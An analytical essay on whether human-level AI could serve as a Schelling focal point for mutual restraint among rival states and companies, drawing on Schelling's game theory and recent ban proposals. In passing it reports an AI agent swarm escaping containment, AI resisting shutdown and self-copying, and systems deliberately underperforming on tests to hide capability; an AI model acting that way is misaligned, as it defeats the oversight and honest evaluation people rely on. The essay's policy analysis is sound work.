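# Human-level capability as a Schelling point for mutual restraint in AI

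## Schelling's focal points and why some limits hold

A focal point, also called a Schelling point, is an option that people pick because each expects the others to pick it. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, largely while thinking about war. He wanted to know how enemies who distrust each other, and may not even be talking, can keep to a limit on how they fight.

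States and companies racing to build more capable AI have a similar problem, and one candidate for a shared limit is human level. Human-level AI matches the capability of humans, though people dispute which humans, on which tasks and at what speed. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human capability across most or all cognitive tasks. Schelling worked out what makes a limit hold between rivals who have no way to force each other to keep it. Whether "no AI beyond human level" could hold depends in part on those conditions.

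### Bargaining without words

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, began with a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price in some range. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. So neither has a reason to stand firm at that price rather than the next one. "There is no resting place," Schelling writes. People do close deals, which he explains mostly by commitment. If a buyer has made a binding and visible bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller must either accept that price or lose the sale.

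A year later, Schelling (1957), in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, offered an explanation that does not require either side to restrict its own options. Some outcomes stand out, and both sides can see that they do. The article, which became the third chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is about tacit bargaining, in which the sides reach an understanding through conduct and expectation, without a negotiated agreement. Each side watches what the other does, knows that the other is watching too, and acts with that in mind.

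The chapter starts with people who want the same thing, such as a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each will go wherever they expect the other to go, so the man can't decide just by asking where his wife would go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling tried puzzles like this on acquaintances from New Haven, Connecticut, a sample he admits was unscientific. When told to meet a stranger in New York City with no place or time arranged, more than half picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, which may reflect where they lived, and nearly everyone picked noon.

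A focal point needs to be unique as well as prominent. When people had to choose a meeting place on a map, they went to the crossroads if there was one crossroads and many houses, and most went to the house if there was one house and many crossroads. A house may be more eye-catching than a crossroads, but if there are three houses, two people who both choose "a house" will probably miss each other.

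Some of Schelling's puzzles set the players' interests against each other. In one, two people, A and B, each name a side of a coin and earn money only if they name the same side. A match on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, and a match on tails pays the reverse. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. The Bs who chose heads accepted the smaller payoff because they could expect the As to choose heads. If both players had held out for $3, neither would have earned anything. This means that a limit between rivals can work while favouring one side, and that a search for the fairest limit may produce one that nobody else would have thought of.

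### Why a retreating army stands at the river

Another puzzle puts two commanders on a map with roads, houses and a river. Each wants as much ground as he can get without a fight. Without talking, each must draw the line his troops will occupy. The armies clash if the lines overlap or leave a sizeable gap between them. Roughly two in three of Schelling's respondents drew their line along the river. The fifteen who chose something else drew fourteen different lines. Roads would have allowed a more even division, but there were several roads and only one river.

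Schelling then considers an army in retreat. If it halts in open country, its position differs only by degree from one half a mile further back, so the attacker has no reason to think it will stay there, and the defender knows the attacker thinks so. Every position in the open therefore invites another push. Schelling concludes that "There is stability at the river— and perhaps nowhere else." The defender can fall back to the river without seeming to be on the run, and the attacker can advance to it without seeming to want the whole country, because both sides can see why someone would stop there. If either side then crosses, the other will read the crossing as the start of something larger.

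The river helps a defender somewhat, but the argument does not depend on that. It applies equally to a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent. He can drop to 50 and refuse to go lower, but if he drops to 49, the other side will assume he will keep conceding. The river and the even split each provide a reason to stop there, and that reason can be weak as long as no other stopping place has a better one.

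Schelling thought focal points still matter when the parties can talk, though less than when they can't. He pointed to long negotiations over complicated formulas that ended in equal shares, or in the shares used in some earlier, irrelevant negotiation. When governments divided the cost of the United Nations relief agency UNRRA, they considered a great variety of proposals and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. Schelling acknowledged that the United States also wanted this figure, so its prominence may not fully explain the outcome. But if he is right, a treaty needs a conspicuous stopping place for some of the same reasons that a silent understanding does.

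### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling's best-known case is poison gas, which the European belligerents of the Second World War did not use on each other's armies. Schelling asked what other rule they could have settled on. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by defenders, or only with a warning. Some of these rules make sense, and some might have been more even-handed. But two enemies guessing at each other's rules would have to guess the same answers about how much gas was allowed, where, and in what circumstances. "No gas" avoids these questions because it is an all-or-none distinction, a difference of kind rather than degree.

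Schelling made the same case about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966). If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, why not eleven, or a hundred? If a particular bridge is a good enough target, there will be a second target nearly as good, and then a third. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) collects long passages from the book.

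By 1960 engineers had built nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists made a serious case that a small, accurately delivered one was just another form of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling largely accepts their account of the physics but denies that it settles anything. The terrain a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border was much like the terrain a hundred miles south of it, but everyone understood that an army crossing that border had done something drastic. A limit usually has to correspond to something real before each side will expect the other to recognise it, but its authority comes from that expectation.

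He also turns the artillery argument around. Because nuclear weapons now came in every size, with every means of delivery, there was no natural break between the smallest use and the largest. People could draw a line anywhere, but any reason they gave for it would support the next line equally well. He illustrates this with a game in which several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they please, and win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicts that people who write simple, all-or-none limits will match and that people who write clever ones will not. He does not report having run the game.

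An all-or-none limit can apply to a narrow category of action, as long as everything in that category is either allowed or banned. The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but no troops. Schelling thought Washington could have added air support and still been understood to be limiting itself to air support. He did not think it could have sent some ground troops and conveyed how many more would follow.

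### What a limit needs

Across these texts the same properties keep coming up:

- A limit should be the only one of its kind in sight. With several equally good candidates, two parties who both want a limit can still settle on different ones.
- It should be simple. In tacit bargaining each side conveys its proposal by the pattern of its actions, and, in the passages that Isegoria collects, Schelling says this leaves little room for fine print.
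- It should be discrete, so that crossing it is a conspicuous act and not a little more of what was already going on. Schelling adds that the point goes beyond making violations easy to detect. A breach has to be dramatic enough to put both sides at risk of finding no other limit.
- Precedent strengthens it. Each war in which nobody uses a weapon adds to the expectation that nobody will use it in the next, and Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, could look back on six decades without a nuclear weapon fired in anger.
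- Both sides have to recognise it, and what stands out depends on who is looking. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain may head for the centre. Only people versed in mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

This list does not include fairness or technical merit. A limit can be the one that holds even if it is arbitrary, lopsided and hard to defend on engineering grounds.

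People can also create some of these properties. Schelling imagines two people in a plane, one of whom idly remarks that if he ever had to find somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The other thinks this is stupid but doesn't say so. Then the engine fails, they parachute out separately, and both go to the hill. The remark made the hill a focal point without the other person's consent, because there was no rival proposal.

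The more recent online essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* extends the term further. It imagines Gandhi being paid a million dollars for each pill he takes, with each pill making him slightly less like himself, and suggests that he swear an oath to stop at five. Only the oath distinguishes five pills from six, so this seems closer to Schelling's commitment tactics of 1956 than to a focal point like the river. An oath may work for one man binding his future self, but two rivals would each have to believe the other's oath.

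Limits can also weaken. Schelling expected that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would largely discredit the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons for every later war. He also thought a government could deliberately erode the distinction, for instance by using nuclear explosives to move earth in construction, or strengthen it by negotiating a ban on tests. In a footnote, he notes that a party that dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it by finding several definitions for every term and adding irrelevant considerations.

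Schelling had some evidence that adding details can weaken a focal point. In one puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking, and 12 of 16 respondents divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead. "Human level" is a loose term, which leaves plenty of room to use the same tactic against it.

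All-or-none limits also have a drawback. If everyone believes that a war will get out of hand once the first nuclear weapon is fired, that belief makes everyone reluctant to fire one. But if somebody does, the same belief makes each side expect rapid escalation, which could help cause it. The excerpts in Isegoria include Schelling's account of US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who in 1962 proposed that even a major nuclear war might spare cities. McNamara was trying to set a second limit in case the first failed.

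### An illustration: ten possible limits

In an illustrative game with invented payoffs, two rivals each choose one of ten limits, numbered from 1 (strictest) to 10 (loosest), or choose to ignore limits. They choose at the same time and cannot talk. If both choose the same limit, each gets 3. If one chooses a looser limit than the other, or ignores limits when the other does not, that rival gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both ignore limits, each gets 1.

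An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Suppose both players hold to limit 4. A player who loosens the limit alone drops from a payoff of 3 to 2, and one who tightens it alone drops from 3 to 0, so neither gains by changing. The same is true of every other shared limit, which makes ten equilibria. In an eleventh, both players ignore limits, because a player who adopts one alone falls from 1 to 0. Both prefer any of the ten to the eleventh, but they can't use the payoffs to choose among the ten.

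Suppose each player picks a limit at random. They match one time in ten. Otherwise, each is equally likely to have the higher or the lower limit, so the average payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.2. A player who ignored limits would get 2 every time against the same random rival. So even if two parties both want restraint, each has a reason to give up on it when neither knows where the other will stop.

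| Choice against a rival who picks a limit at random | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Limit 1 | 0.3 |
| Limit 5 | 1.1 |
| A random limit | 1.2 |
| Limit 9 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 2.0 |
| Limit 10 | 2.1 |

The loosest limit does best, so a player who is unsure of the other will drift toward it. This is harmless in the game, because two players who end up at limit 10 still get 3 each. In a real arms race, the loosest available limit might protect against very little.

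Suppose instead that something makes limit 4 stand out, as the river does for one line on the map. Each player thinks there is some chance that the other has noticed this and will hold to 4, and that otherwise the other will pick at random. Holding to 4 is the best choice once that chance exceeds about 55 per cent. The threshold is about 64 per cent if limit 1 stands out instead, and about 17 per cent for limit 9. So a strict limit needs a more conspicuous landmark than a loose one, at least with these payoffs, because when one player holds to a strict limit without knowing the other's choice, the other is more likely to exceed it.

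### Selecting an equilibrium and creating one

If the payoff for exceeding the other player's limit is 4 instead of 2, each player gains by breaking any shared limit, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which both ignore limits. Marking limit 4 more clearly would not change this.

*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) compares two standard games in which each player is either friendly or aggressive. In the stag hunt, two friendly players get 5 each, two aggressive players get 2 each, and an aggressive player facing a friendly one gets 4 while the friendly one gets 0. A player who expects the other to be friendly does better by being friendly too (5 rather than 4), so the players need to expect friendliness of each other, and a focal point can create that expectation. In the prisoners' dilemma, two friendly players get 3 each, and an aggressive player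 facing a friendly one gets 5. Each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, so a promise to be friendly is not credible.

A focal point helps two sides settle on one limit among several that each would already find worth keeping as long as the other kept it, but it does not make restraint worthwhile in the first place.

The prospect of future dealings can create an equilibrium that a single game lacks. In Myerson's example, the same two players play the prisoners' dilemma and then the stag hunt, each planning to be friendly until somebody is aggressive and to be aggressive from then on. A player who cheats gains 2 in the first game (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the second (2 instead of 5), so neither cheats. Long relationships between patient players typically create a great many equilibria, and the players again need a focal point to settle on one.

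Schelling wrote that his analysis gave no strong new sense of how likely enemies are to reach a tacit agreement, and that the limits observed in Korea and the Second World War were more persuasive on that question than his reasoning. His analysis did offer an idea of where to look for the terms. He also saw that one side may not want a limit at all. If the United States would answer a local attack with nuclear weapons only when it was confident that the war would stay small, the Soviet Union had a reason to refuse any discussion of keeping wars small.

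For AI, the first question is whether the governments and companies in the race would each rather stop together than carry on, given what they could gain by continuing while the others held back. If they would, the second question is whether human level is a clear boundary, like a river, or whether a system slightly past it looks much like one slightly short of it.

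## The case that rivals could stop at human level

The most public advocates of a limit at or just above human level are campaigners, scientists and politicians. They include Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk; Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI; and Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary. None of them argues from Schelling, and at least one writer who started from Schelling's lecture on nuclear restraint suggested drawing the line at model size instead. But taken together, the campaigners' arguments make human level look a lot like Schelling's river, a line that everybody can see, that both sides have a reason to stop at, and that neither gains by crossing.

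### A limit that needs no explaining

Every society already knows roughly what people can do. A minister who has never heard of training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model) can understand "smarter than us". No company or government invented human ability as a standard, so a state can adopt it without giving in to a rival's proposal.

Politicians already use human-level intelligence as a limit. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he described as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

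The best-known appeal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg covered it on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

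The signatories have little else in common. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and the actor Stephen Fry. The Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in that month's newsletter and later gave a count of 134,015 in its list of open letters.

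Of all these appeals, the Institute's comes closest to Schelling's reasoning, because the Institute says it wants to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The highest hill became a meeting place for Schelling's two parachutists because one of them had mentioned it aloud, which made it common knowledge between them.

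The announcement is weaker evidence about rivals. Nearly all the people it lists are from North America and Europe, so it shows that the idea has support across party lines there, but it is little help in judging whether Beijing would expect Washington to stop at the same place.

The polls have a similar problem. In the Institute's own US poll, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development as it stood. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of that 95 per cent may want regulated development or have no view. A second poll, of 1,004 likely US voters in March 2026, found 69 per cent support for a conditional prohibition. It accompanies *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a coalition's statement of principles.

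Both polls asked people about a limit the pollsters had already named. Schelling's respondents had to come up with the meeting place themselves, which is why their matching answers were meaningful. A closer test would ask people in several countries to name a limit on AI that they would expect a rival to choose, without suggesting any.

People can also recognise the same idea but disagree about where it applies. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement describes it as outperforming all humans at "most" of them. On the day Sanders floated his ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches humans in all areas. Two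 governments could both favour a limit at human level and disagree about whether anyone had already reached it.

### Why the line would fall there

Defenders of human level as a stopping point say it makes sense because people lose the ability to supervise AI at roughly that level.

Aguirre uses chess to explain part of the reason. If you could predict every move of a program that beats you, you could play those moves yourself and stop losing to it. So you can't oversee a stronger system by working out in advance what it will do. He also doubts that each generation of AI could supervise the next. He imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader leaves instructions for a second-grader, who leaves instructions for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to go well, but General Motors would not end up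 doing what the fern wants.

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Browne compares superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons. He expects it to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. By contrast, he says, leading AI scientists now report that they see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers.

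This is a good reason to worry about AI far above human level, but a less precise reason to stop at human level, because people often check work they could not have produced. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she would never have found. Control can also fail before AI is superintelligent. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti warns about superintelligence by citing a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke out of containment and into another company in the summer of 2026. Those agents were not superintelligent by his own definition, which requires systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity.

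On Schelling's account, a rough reason for choosing a limit may be enough, as it was at the river. The roughness matters more for safety, because rivals could keep to a limit at human level and still lose control of an AI system below it.

### What a rival would gain by crossing

In his RUSI commentary, Browne argues that every state would lose if anybody built an AI system beyond human control. Miotti makes the same argument in the online magazine Persuasion and adds that a state would lose even if its own developers built the system. According to Pinsent Masons, the sponsor of a British bill to ban superintelligence called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". Aguirre says that a race between the United States and China would only decide which country superintelligence takes over first.

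If both governments were certain that they could neither control superintelligence nor survive it, they would hardly need a focal point, because neither would build it regardless of what the other did. The difficulty is that they are uncertain, and a government might think that both it and its rival have some chance of controlling the system.

Invented payoffs illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose whoever builds superintelligence first has a 50 per cent chance of controlling it. A state that controls it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If nobody controls it, both lose 100. If both states build it, each is equally likely to be first.

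| Average payoff to a state | Rival stops | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stops | 0 | −55 |
| It builds | −45 | −50 |

Each state should do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival stops, a state that builds alone loses 45 on average. If the rival builds, a state loses 50 by building too and 55 by stopping. Both would much prefer to stop together. This has the structure of Myerson's stag hunt, where a focal point can help players coordinate.

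The result depends on how confident each state is that it would control the system it builds. Once the chance of control exceeds about 91 per cent, building is the better choice even if the rival stops, and the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma. One overconfident government is enough to break the agreement. The claim that no state gains from a system nobody controls is true almost by definition, but it leads to restraint only if both governments doubt that they would be in control.

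Aguirre thinks that China and the United States must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and only then can an agreement reassure them about each other. His example is that no military has chosen to raise an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although it is probably possible. He concedes that outsiders have a poor record of stopping a major power from developing something it badly wants.

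Each side would also need to be able to monitor the other. Miotti argues in Persuasion that this is possible because advanced AI depends on a narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. States in the agreement could use export controls or sanctions against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, which would reduce the gain from going past human level. But Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring harder, perhaps impossible, within a few years.

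### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The most detailed proposal is Aguirre's. Its 2025 version denies that there is a single human level, because people differ enormously in what they can do and an AI system will be far ahead of them on some tasks and behind on others. Aguirre draws the line at "full AGI", a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can pick up new skills. This is beyond any individual human and closer to what a large group of top experts could do together.

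The danger, in his view, comes from combining three properties:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take consequential actions without much human oversight. Self-driving cars qualify and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, does not.
- It has strong generality if it can do many kinds of task, including ones that nobody trained it for. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
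- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, and for a general system this has to hold across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies, and so does OpenAI's o3, but GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre would allow many kinds of AI. A company could build a narrow system that far outperforms people at protein folding, a capable general system that only answers questions, or an autonomous assistant of limited ability. Restrictions would tighten as a system combined high capability, generality and autonomy. At the upper levels, a developer would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system's risk is acceptably low.

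| System | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
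| Above either computing cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Only the last row is an outright ban. For a system strong in all three properties, Aguirre relies on official approval and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. He expects that companies facing these rules would not build full AGI until they could make it controllable.

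The proposal would cap training at 10²⁷ calculations in total, which was more than anyone had used at the time, and running a system at 10²⁰ calculations a second. Chips could enforce these caps by requiring renewed cryptographic permission to keep working. The United States would first pause larger training runs, then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips to set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

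These numbers are only loosely connected to human ability. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 can keep up with human reading and writing on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so the running cap would let it go 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But o3 used so much computation on a set of abstract puzzles that matching the speed of a competent human would have taken about 10²⁰ calculations a second, the full amount the cap allows.

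The training cap would also have to fall over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable models, something that needs 10²⁷ calculations today would need about 10²⁵ in five years. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the cap as this happens, but the rivals would then have to negotiate over degree again each time, which is the "some gas" problem. His scheme uses human level as the reason for stopping and the caps as limits that inspectors can check.

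### What a ban would leave alone

ControlAI wants a simpler rule that would ban superintelligence and leave other AI development free to continue. It has shared a draft bill to that effect with congressional offices in both US parties. Miotti writes that a prohibition on superintelligence "is not about AI in general", which he considers vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness.

Miotti contrasts this with "pacing", the slower development that several AI companies' chief executives endorsed in September 2026. He thinks slowing down would do nothing about the extinction risk. Another argument against pacing, which Miotti doesn't make, draws on Schelling. "Slower" is a matter of degree, so two rivals could each believe they had slowed down while accusing the other of racing. "No superintelligence" at least has the form of an all-or-none rule, like supplying equipment but no troops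 in Indochina, and it doesn't restrict other AI development.

That freedom makes the rule easier for governments to accept, but it also allows each rival to build up to the limit. The closer they get, the less time either would have to respond if the other crossed it, and the more each would gain from crossing it by a small amount. Aguirre's rising requirements partly address this problem, but they involve several limits where ControlAI has one.

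Supporters of the ban also disagree about how long it should last. Sanders wants it to be permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said in the Institute's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. An exit clause may make the limit easier to accept at first. But a government that wants to cross the limit could argue that scientists have already reached a broad consensus, because the Statement doesn't specify who decides when they have.

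Stopping also has drawbacks. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that hampering AI might block the tools people need against other catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike or runaway climate change. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would come more slowly, but he thinks narrow, controllable tools could provide most of the benefits, and that humanity could still build more powerful systems later if it learned to do so safely. A government that expects a decisive benefit soon will find waiting harder to accept, even if it agrees about the risk.

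### Building the limit into the system

All these proposals limit what a system can do, which somebody then has to measure. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed limiting how developers build systems instead. Their approach, called cognitive emulation, aims for a system that reasons in steps like those a person would take, with each step open to inspection. It does not involve simulating a brain's neurons.

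Developers normally make a model more capable by training a larger neural network, whose inner workings they don't understand. Under cognitive emulation, they would use such networks as little as possible, keep track of where they used them, and build the system from parts with limited, understandable jobs. If the system planned a factory, an engineer could follow the plan and see why each step led to the next. Leahy and Alfour wanted systems with roughly human abilities and limitations, so that people could predict what the systems couldn't do. Some of what people have learned from managing other people might also apply to managing these systems.

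Rivals could define the limit by how a system is built, requiring it to work entirely through human-sized steps that can be inspected. Systems that score just below and just above human level on a test differ only by degree, and a developer could hide the difference by having a system underperform. Replacing the inspectable steps with a large opaque network would be a recognisable change in kind, even if the test scores stayed the same.

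Other proposals also limit how AI systems are designed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says developers must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and 76 per cent of voters in its poll agreed. Aguirre suggests combining several AI components with ordinary software, so that no single component comes close to AGI and people can follow what passes between the components. He also hopes for mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties, such as that a human can shut it down, but so far such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

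Nobody has publicly shown that cognitive emulation can produce a general system with roughly human abilities whose limits hold when people try hard to get past them. One difficulty is that a modern language model used as a component is itself opaque and already better than most people at some things. Another is that the steps a system writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. And a thousand copies taking human-sized steps at high speed could together do far more than a human, so the limit would also have to cover speed and the number of copies.

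It would probably also be slower and more expensive than training a large, opaque network, which gives each rival a reason to abandon it. Aguirre argues that caps on computation would remove much of the opaque network's advantage. Checking the construction would still mean letting outsiders look inside a rival's most valuable systems, whereas inspectors can find a large data centre in satellite images.

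## The case that human level is no stopping place

A limit at human level can only work if rivals recognise the same stopping point and find it worth stopping there. Five arguments suggest they would not. Most were made about other questions, such as when to pause or how fast AI progresses, so they need some adapting before they apply to a limit between rivals.

### An arbitrary point on a longer scale

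In a 2015 talk, excerpted by the Cambridge research centre CSER, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train journey. Developers work for many years to reach the intelligence of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the "village idiot". A few moments later, the AI surpasses Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist. Bostrom said the train "doesn't stop at humanville station" and would probably rush straight through.

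Bostrom took this picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says that people picture intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other humans. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place, since their brains have the same parts, and the scale continues far past both of them. Yudkowsky also thinks human brains are badly suited to science, because they evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. If he is right, it would be a coincidence for machines to reach their limit at the human level.

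The diagram has no units, and people disagree about the spacing. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky's examples of minds beyond Einstein come from science fiction, and he admits that fiction isn't evidence.

Language models learn from text that humans wrote, but Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that this need not limit them to human level, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes a list of large numbers with their prime factors can start with two primes and multiply them. A model given the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Commenters disputed some of his reasoning, but even a persistent critic accepted that the training keeps rewarding improvement past human level. That doesn't guarantee that a model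 will improve that far. Another commenter pointed out that developers no longer rely on human text alone, so it no longer mattered in practice what that text could produce by itself.

Human level can still be a focal point despite all this. It can be an arbitrary place to stop and still be the one everybody thinks of, like the Soviet–Iranian border in Schelling's example, which is arbitrary with respect to the terrain.

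The speed of AI progress, which Bostrom illustrates with his train, is a bigger problem. An army can see a river ahead and halt. If AI passed through the human range in a few months, rivals would have only those months to notice, agree on what they had seen and stop their projects.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that AI would advance so quickly. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he agrees that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a man and a mouse, but denies that developers would therefore cross the smaller gap faster. He reasons that researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking everyone shares, because there are so few Einsteins. Davis also denies that running a human-level machine faster would make it superintelligent, since a machine a tenth as fast could do the same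 things in ten times as long. That argument is less reassuring in a race, where a rival that did ten years of research in one might win.

### No single scale

Davis's more basic objection is that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Processing speed and memory size are quantities of that kind, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. There is no useful measure of intelligence across animals, or even a definition. Without a single scale, Bostrom's train analogy fails, but "beyond human level" has no definite meaning either.

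Whether an AI system is beyond human level depends on how much each skill counts. A system might be better than anyone at mathematics, average at writing, and worse than a child at finding its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. A rule against systems that beat people at even one task would ban pocket calculators. If the rule covered only systems that beat people at every task, a developer could comply by leaving one skill out, and the system could still be very dangerous. A rule between these extremes needs a list of tasks with a weight for each, and rivals with different strengths will want different weights.

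A system that is better than every person at every task is beyond human level however the tasks are weighted, and one that is worse at everything is below it. Between these clear cases is a wide range in which people disagree about whether a system has reached human level. Real systems may spend years in that range, which is a problem for using human level as a focal point.

One response is to stop before AI reaches the human-level band. Davis had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research "far short of human intelligence", along the lines of the Asilomar guidelines for research on recombinant DNA. In 2014 he didn't expect such restrictions to affect any research in the foreseeable future. But "far short" is also a matter of degree, so rivals would need some other landmark to know where to stop.

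### Terms that each side defines for itself

An online essay, *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, is about which AI policies large numbers of people could coordinate around. Its main example is "Shut it all down", the slogan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt dangerous AI research. According to the essay, a message to a large group has room for "about five words". People garble ideas as they pass them on, often in ways that suit them, and companies lobby for exceptions. If the idea is a focal point, someone who hears a garbled version can still work out the original.

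The essay contrasts this with a rule to shut everything down only if there is evidence that AGI models deceive people and seek power unprompted. That rule has what the essay calls free variables, terms that people can define to their own advantage. People can dispute what counts as evidence and how much power-seeking is too much. A cap on training compute has one too, because people can always ask why the cap isn't ten times higher or lower.

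The rule "no AI beyond human level" does badly on this test, though the essay doesn't apply the test to it. Somebody has to decide which humans to compare the system with, which tasks to include, how long the system may take and how many copies may work together. If each of these four questions has three reasonable answers, the rule has 81 versions. A company whose models are best at programming will prefer a version in which programming counts for little, and a government that is behind will prefer one that its rival has already broken. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong rejects any fixed threshold.

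Even the essay's model slogan has this problem. According to the essay, MIRI wants governments to pause all AI research that involves "smarter-than-human systems". The slogan avoids loose terms only by leaving "it" undefined.

But people can settle free variables. The essay says that a compute cap isn't a focal point "until" its number becomes one, which implies that a number can. Few people could say why adulthood should begin at 18 rather than 17 or 19, but where the law says 18, everyone knows the number. An idle remark was enough to make the highest hill a meeting place for Schelling's parachutists. A well-known test could come to stand for human level in the same way. This works best if there is only one such test, because if several companies and governments each publish their own, rivals must again choose among many. One commenter on the essay doubts that people can create focal points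 deliberately, because ideas usually spread first and people coordinate around them later, without much thought.

A limit would also have to compete with simpler slogans. The essay's most worrying example is "We must beat China", which becomes truer as it spreads. The more the US does to stop China from winning, the more reason China has to see American AI as a threat and to race. Support for a ban doesn't strengthen itself this way, because governments' agreement to one doesn't persuade people who want to go faster.

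### One more small step

An ancient puzzle, the sorites, asks how many grains of sand make a heap. One grain isn't a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so apparently no amount of sand is a heap. The same reasoning applies to a limit on capability:

1. A system well below human level doesn't breach the limit.
2. If a system doesn't breach the limit, a very slightly more capable one doesn't either.
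3. So no system breaches the limit, however capable it is.

The conclusion is absurd, but a developer can use the second premise every time it trains a new model. Each model is only a little better than the last, and nobody objected to the last. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* mentions a similar failure inside organisations, the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to departures from a rule until they stop noticing them. According to the essay, this could happen even in a single international AI organisation with no competitors.

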